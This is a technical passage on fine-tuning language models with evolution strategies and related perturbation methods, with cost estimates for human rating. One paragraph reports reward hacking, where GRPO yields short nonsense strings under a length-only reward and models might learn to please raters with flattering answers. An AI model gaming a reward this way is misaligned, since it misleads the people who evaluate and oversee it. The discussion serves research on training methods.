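The bounds for perturbation methods grow with the number of parameters, and a language model has billions. For a model with d = 7 billion whose quality lies between 0 and 1, the earlier bound of Hd/ε² is about 700 billion evaluations for a gradient length of 0.1, even if every evaluation returns the exact value of V. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model of this size with 15,000 evaluations and more than doubled its accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle.

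They took 500 steps with 30 perturbations each, which gives very poor estimates of the gradient. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) gives the expected squared error for N Gaussian directions and a locally linear V as (d + 1)‖g‖²/N, almost the same as the earlier figure for Spall's method. For 256 parameters and 8,192 directions, the formula implies an angle of about 10 degrees between the estimate and the gradient, close to the 10 to 12 degrees that Kaya and Hashemi measured in small blocks of a language model. For 7 billion parameters and 30 directions, the angle is 89.996 degrees. The theory is right about the error, so we still need to explain why such poor estimates are useful.

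### Effective dimension

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced MeZO in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. MeZO adapts Spall's method to language models and needs little more memory than running the model. They argue that most of the error in the estimated direction is harmless because it moves the model in ways that barely affect quality.

Nearly all of ĝ is random, so the curvature of V along ĝ is close to the average over all d independent directions. The effective rank r is the sum of the curvatures in those directions divided by the largest one, L, so the average curvature is rL/d. The earlier formula for the gain from a step of ηĝ instead subtracts (L/2)η²‖ĝ‖², which assumes the largest curvature along the whole step.

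With exact evaluations and n directions, multiplying the squared length of the random part of ĝ by the average curvature gives

(d‖g‖²/n) × (rL/d) = rL‖g‖²/n,

and d cancels. The best step then achieves about n/(n + r) of an exact step's guaranteed gain, instead of n/(n + d). If r is 200, 30 directions achieve 13% of it, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion.

The argument requires low effective rank everywhere near the current parameters, which is a stricter condition than it may seem. Suppose 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and a billion others have a curvature of one ten-millionth. The weak directions add 100 to the sum of the curvatures, which doubles the effective rank r to 200. If their curvature were one thousandth, r would be about a million.

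Measuring the effective rank of a large language model takes too much computation, so Malladi and colleagues rely on indirect evidence. MeZO did not converge substantially faster when it adjusted far fewer parameters, although it should have if the number of parameters determined its speed. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning succeeded in a subspace with fewer than 200 dimensions.

A later observation by Qiu and colleagues fits the same explanation. They compared how far individual parameters moved during fine-tuning with what a random walk would produce, and found little difference for most models on the arithmetic puzzle. Performance had improved greatly, so most of the movement was apparently random and didn't harm the score. It could still have harmed abilities the score didn't measure.

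### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A program checked the answers, so the scores contained no rating errors. They also contained no sampling noise, because each perturbed model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and so gave the same answer every time.

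They compared evolution strategies with PPO and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. All methods received the same number of scored answers. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles each method solved. The GRPO results use groups of 30 answers.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
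|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth as many scored answers to match the other methods. They used the same settings throughout, while PPO and GRPO each used the best of four settings for each model.

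The all-or-nothing reward may explain part of the gap. A model that solves 0.1% of puzzles produces a correct answer in only about 3% of groups of 30. If every answer in a group gets the same score, GRPO does not favour any of them. People's ratings out of seven would usually differ between answers, so the gap may be smaller with human feedback.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with a reward based only on length. With little or no penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense. Evolution strategies never produced them, even without a penalty. The researchers suggest that a trick is harder to exploit if it has to keep working when the parameters change slightly. This is plausible for a narrow trick, but a model that had learned to please raters with long or flattering answers would still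 do so after a small change. The test also used only two training prompts and eight evaluation prompts.

### Making large populations affordable

A perturbation of every parameter is as large as the model, so testing thousands at once takes a lot of memory traffic. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reduces this traffic with a method called EGGROLL. For each m × n matrix of parameters, EGGROLL draws two thin random matrices, A (m × r) and B (n × r), and uses ABᵀ/√r as the perturbation. (This r is the rank of a perturbation, not the effective rank of the curvature.) With r = 1, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The sum of many such perturbations can still change the matrix in any direction.

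Low-rank perturbations made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. Little accuracy is lost, since Kaya and Hashemi calculate that rank-one perturbations raise the variance by only 0.098% at a width of 4,096. However, they also construct an objective on which rank-one updates move away from a maximum, because the average update is no longer the gradient of any objective. On quadratic objectives the average update is exactly right, and in their language-model tests rank eight gave no reliable improvement over rank one.

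Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and describe it as competitive with GRPO. Each method ran on one GPU, where EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at a time and GRPO could generate 64. EGGROLL made 618 updates and GRPO made 915. If each update used one full batch, EGGROLL needed about 633,000 scored answers and GRPO about 59,000. The extra scoring hardly matters when a program does it, but it would matter with human raters.

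They also trained a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576, and found that pretraining required large populations. Using 30 perturbations may therefore have worked only because the starting model was already good.

Kaya and Hashemi's method, LOO-ROLL, evaluates each perturbation once, instead of once added and once subtracted. It subtracts the average score of the other perturbed models from each model's score. With the same number of evaluations it can try twice as many directions, which roughly halves the squared error. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% with LOO-ROLL and 44.7% with EGGROLL after equal running time, in which LOO-ROLL made 523 updates and EGGROLL made 200. When both methods made the same number of updates with the same number of evaluations, the gap was 0.6 points. Taking more steps therefore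 helped far more than making each step more accurate, which agrees with the earlier argument for spreading ratings over many small steps.

The halving of the error would mostly disappear with human raters because rating errors affect both methods equally, as in the earlier comparison of one-score and two-score estimates.

The rewards in all these language-model experiments came from programs or known answers, so the experiments don't test learning from human ratings or from a reward model. *ESSAM* (2026) also uses evolution strategies, applying them to mathematical reasoning in combination with sharpness-aware training, which favours parameter settings whose neighbours also score well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies because its score depends on the relationship between two outputs, a direct response and a "meta answer". That relationship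 is awkward to train with ordinary gradient descent on single examples.

### ComPO and stored preferences

*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brings perturbation closer to human feedback by using stored preference pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. A perturbed model wins a comparison with the current model if it makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. Any other result counts as a loss.

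A computer chooses between the perturbed models by calculating four probabilities for a pair of stored answers, which were judged before training began. Nobody rates the models or reads their outputs. In the experiments, the pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model supplied the judgements. The method avoids the cost of collecting ratings during training, but its results provide little evidence of how well perturbation works with new ratings.

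The practical version perturbs only the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. At each step it works as follows:

1. Test 1,600 to 1,800 random perturbations, depending on the model.
2. Add up the winning directions and the reversed losing directions, and scale the result to length one.
3. Set small entries to zero.
4. Move further when more perturbations won, or skip the step if no more than 20% did.

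This takes less computation than the sparse recovery that Cai and colleagues use, which it replaces. Chen and colleagues report that for Mistral-7B, the third stage keeps about 1% of the output layer's entries, of which there are about 131 million. This isn't evidence that the gradient is sparse, because 1.2% of the entries would exceed the threshold even if they were all normally distributed noise.

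A more basic problem is that the convergence theorem assumes an objective that can't exist for an ordinary language model. This objective must be smooth and improve exactly when the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. If a small change to the parameters makes both answers more probable, neither the old nor the new model beats the other, so the objective must have the same value for both. An ordinary model's gradients for the two answers are neither exactly aligned nor exactly opposed, so such changes usually cover a whole range of directions, and a smooth function that is flat in all of them has a gradient of zero. If this holds at every parameter setting, the objective is constant, which contradicts the assumption that some changes improve it.

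ComPO is meant for "noisy" pairs, but it defines noise by the reference model's probabilities, not by errors in the labels. A pair is noisy if the log-probabilities of its two answers under that model differ by at most 3, so that neither answer is more than about 20 times as probable as the other. A pair with a unanimous, correct label can therefore count as noisy, and one with a random label can count as clean.

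Chen and colleagues first ran DPO on the clean pairs and then ComPO on 100 noisy pairs. The table compares this method with DPO on all pairs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a model's answers beat a baseline's, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, with ComPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
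| Mistral-Base-7B | 9.7% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 24.1% | 26.2% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3-Base-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 32.6% | 35.8% | 22.9% | 23.1% |

The ComPO figures are the best of five runs, so they probably overstate the usual gain. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop on Arena-Hard to shorter answers, since the benchmark doesn't correct for length. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the answers on AlpacaEval.

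### Sampling outputs instead of parameters

Reinforcement learning can also work directly from ratings, without perturbing any parameters. It lets the model produce different answers at random and makes the better-rated ones more probable. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability of answer y and r(y) for its true quality. Then V is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all answers, and its gradient is the sum of r(y)∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y),

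g = E[r(y)∇log π(y)], with y drawn from the model.

The REINFORCE estimator replaces this average with a sample of n rated answers:

ĝ = (1/n) Σ s_k ∇log π(y_k),

where s_k is the score of answer y_k. As with PPO, the rater supplies only a number for each answer, so errors that average zero don't bias the estimate.

Sarkar and colleagues derive evolution strategies from the same identity as REINFORCE, but evolution strategies draw the parameters at random instead of the answer.

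Suppose a model gives answers A and B with equal probability, and their true qualities are 6 and 5. Let a be the gradient of the log-odds of A against B. The gradient of the log-probability is then a/2 for A and −a/2 for B. Even with perfect ratings, the estimate from a single answer is 3a for A and −2.5a for B, while the true gradient of expected quality is 0.25a. Subtracting 5.5 from both scores makes the estimate 0.25a for either answer.

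A constant subtracted from every score is called a baseline. It doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero and ∇log π averages zero. Group-based methods such as GRPO use the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline. If four answers score 7, 5, 4 and 4, the average is 5 and the weights are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Including an answer's own score in the average shrinks the expected estimate by a quarter in a group of four. Averaging only the other three scores avoids this.

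If individual ratings have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, the noise adds 1.5² × ‖a‖²/(4n) to the squared error. In the two-answer example, reducing the total squared error to ‖g‖² takes nine ratings with the ideal baseline and 130 without a baseline. Neither number depends on d, whereas a perturbation estimate would need about d directions for the same accuracy, even with perfect ratings.

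The difference comes from parameters that don't affect the answer. Policy gradients leave them unchanged because their entries in ∇log π are zero. Perturbation changes every parameter at once, and a single rating can't be traced to particular parameters, so each rating moves them all.

With output sampling, longer answers make the estimated improvement direction noisier. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token adds another random term to ∇log π. These terms are uncorrelated, so doubling the length of an answer roughly doubles the variance of the estimate for the same rating error. Perturbation avoids this because one random draw determines the whole answer, which Qiu and colleagues give as a reason for its success on tasks with a single score at the end. They cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues in which the number of samples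 needed grows with the square of the number of parameters when exploring parameters, and with the fourth power of the number of steps when exploring actions. The Countdown results show that neither scaling law alone can predict which method will do better.

Perturbation also works when backpropagation is impossible. Sarkar and colleagues' small language model, for instance, used only integers.

### What a step would cost with human raters

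If a rater takes one minute per answer and costs $30 an hour, each rating costs $0.50. The table shows what the published Countdown experiments would have cost at this price if people had rated the answers instead of the checking program. The estimates assume that each of Qiu and colleagues' perturbed models answered all 200 training prompts at every step, and that each of Sarkar and colleagues' updates used one full batch.

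| Method | Ratings per step | Cost per step | Steps | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies (Qiu and colleagues) | 6,000 | $3,000 | 500 | $1.5 million |
| EGGROLL (Sarkar and colleagues) | 1,024 | $512 | 618 | $316,000 |
| GRPO (Sarkar and colleagues) | 64 | $32 | 915 | $29,000 |

These are optimistic figures because they treat a human rating as equal to an exact score. Suppose instead that people mark answers out of seven, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average of 200 ratings then has a standard error of e = 0.106 points. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality among the perturbed models. By the effective-dimension argument, rating errors also push the model mostly in harmless directions, but they still slow training by a factor of about

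1 + e²/s²

when r is much larger than the number of perturbations. If the perturbed models typically differ by s = 0.1 points, the factor is 2.1 and the first run in the table costs about $3.2 million. If s = 0.01, as it might be late in training, the factor is 113 and the run costs about $170 million.

Larger perturbations would make the differences easier to see, but it may not be possible to increase them much without harming the model's performance. Qiu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each parameter. Kaya and Hashemi used the same value and found that raising it to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70% to 100% in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

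Raters also have to finish one step before the next can begin. At 6,000 ratings per step, 100 people would need an hour for each step, so 500 steps would take more than twelve 40-hour weeks. By contrast, raters could make the 300,000 comparisons in the earlier reward-model example in any order, and the comparisons would cost $150,000 at the same price per judgement.
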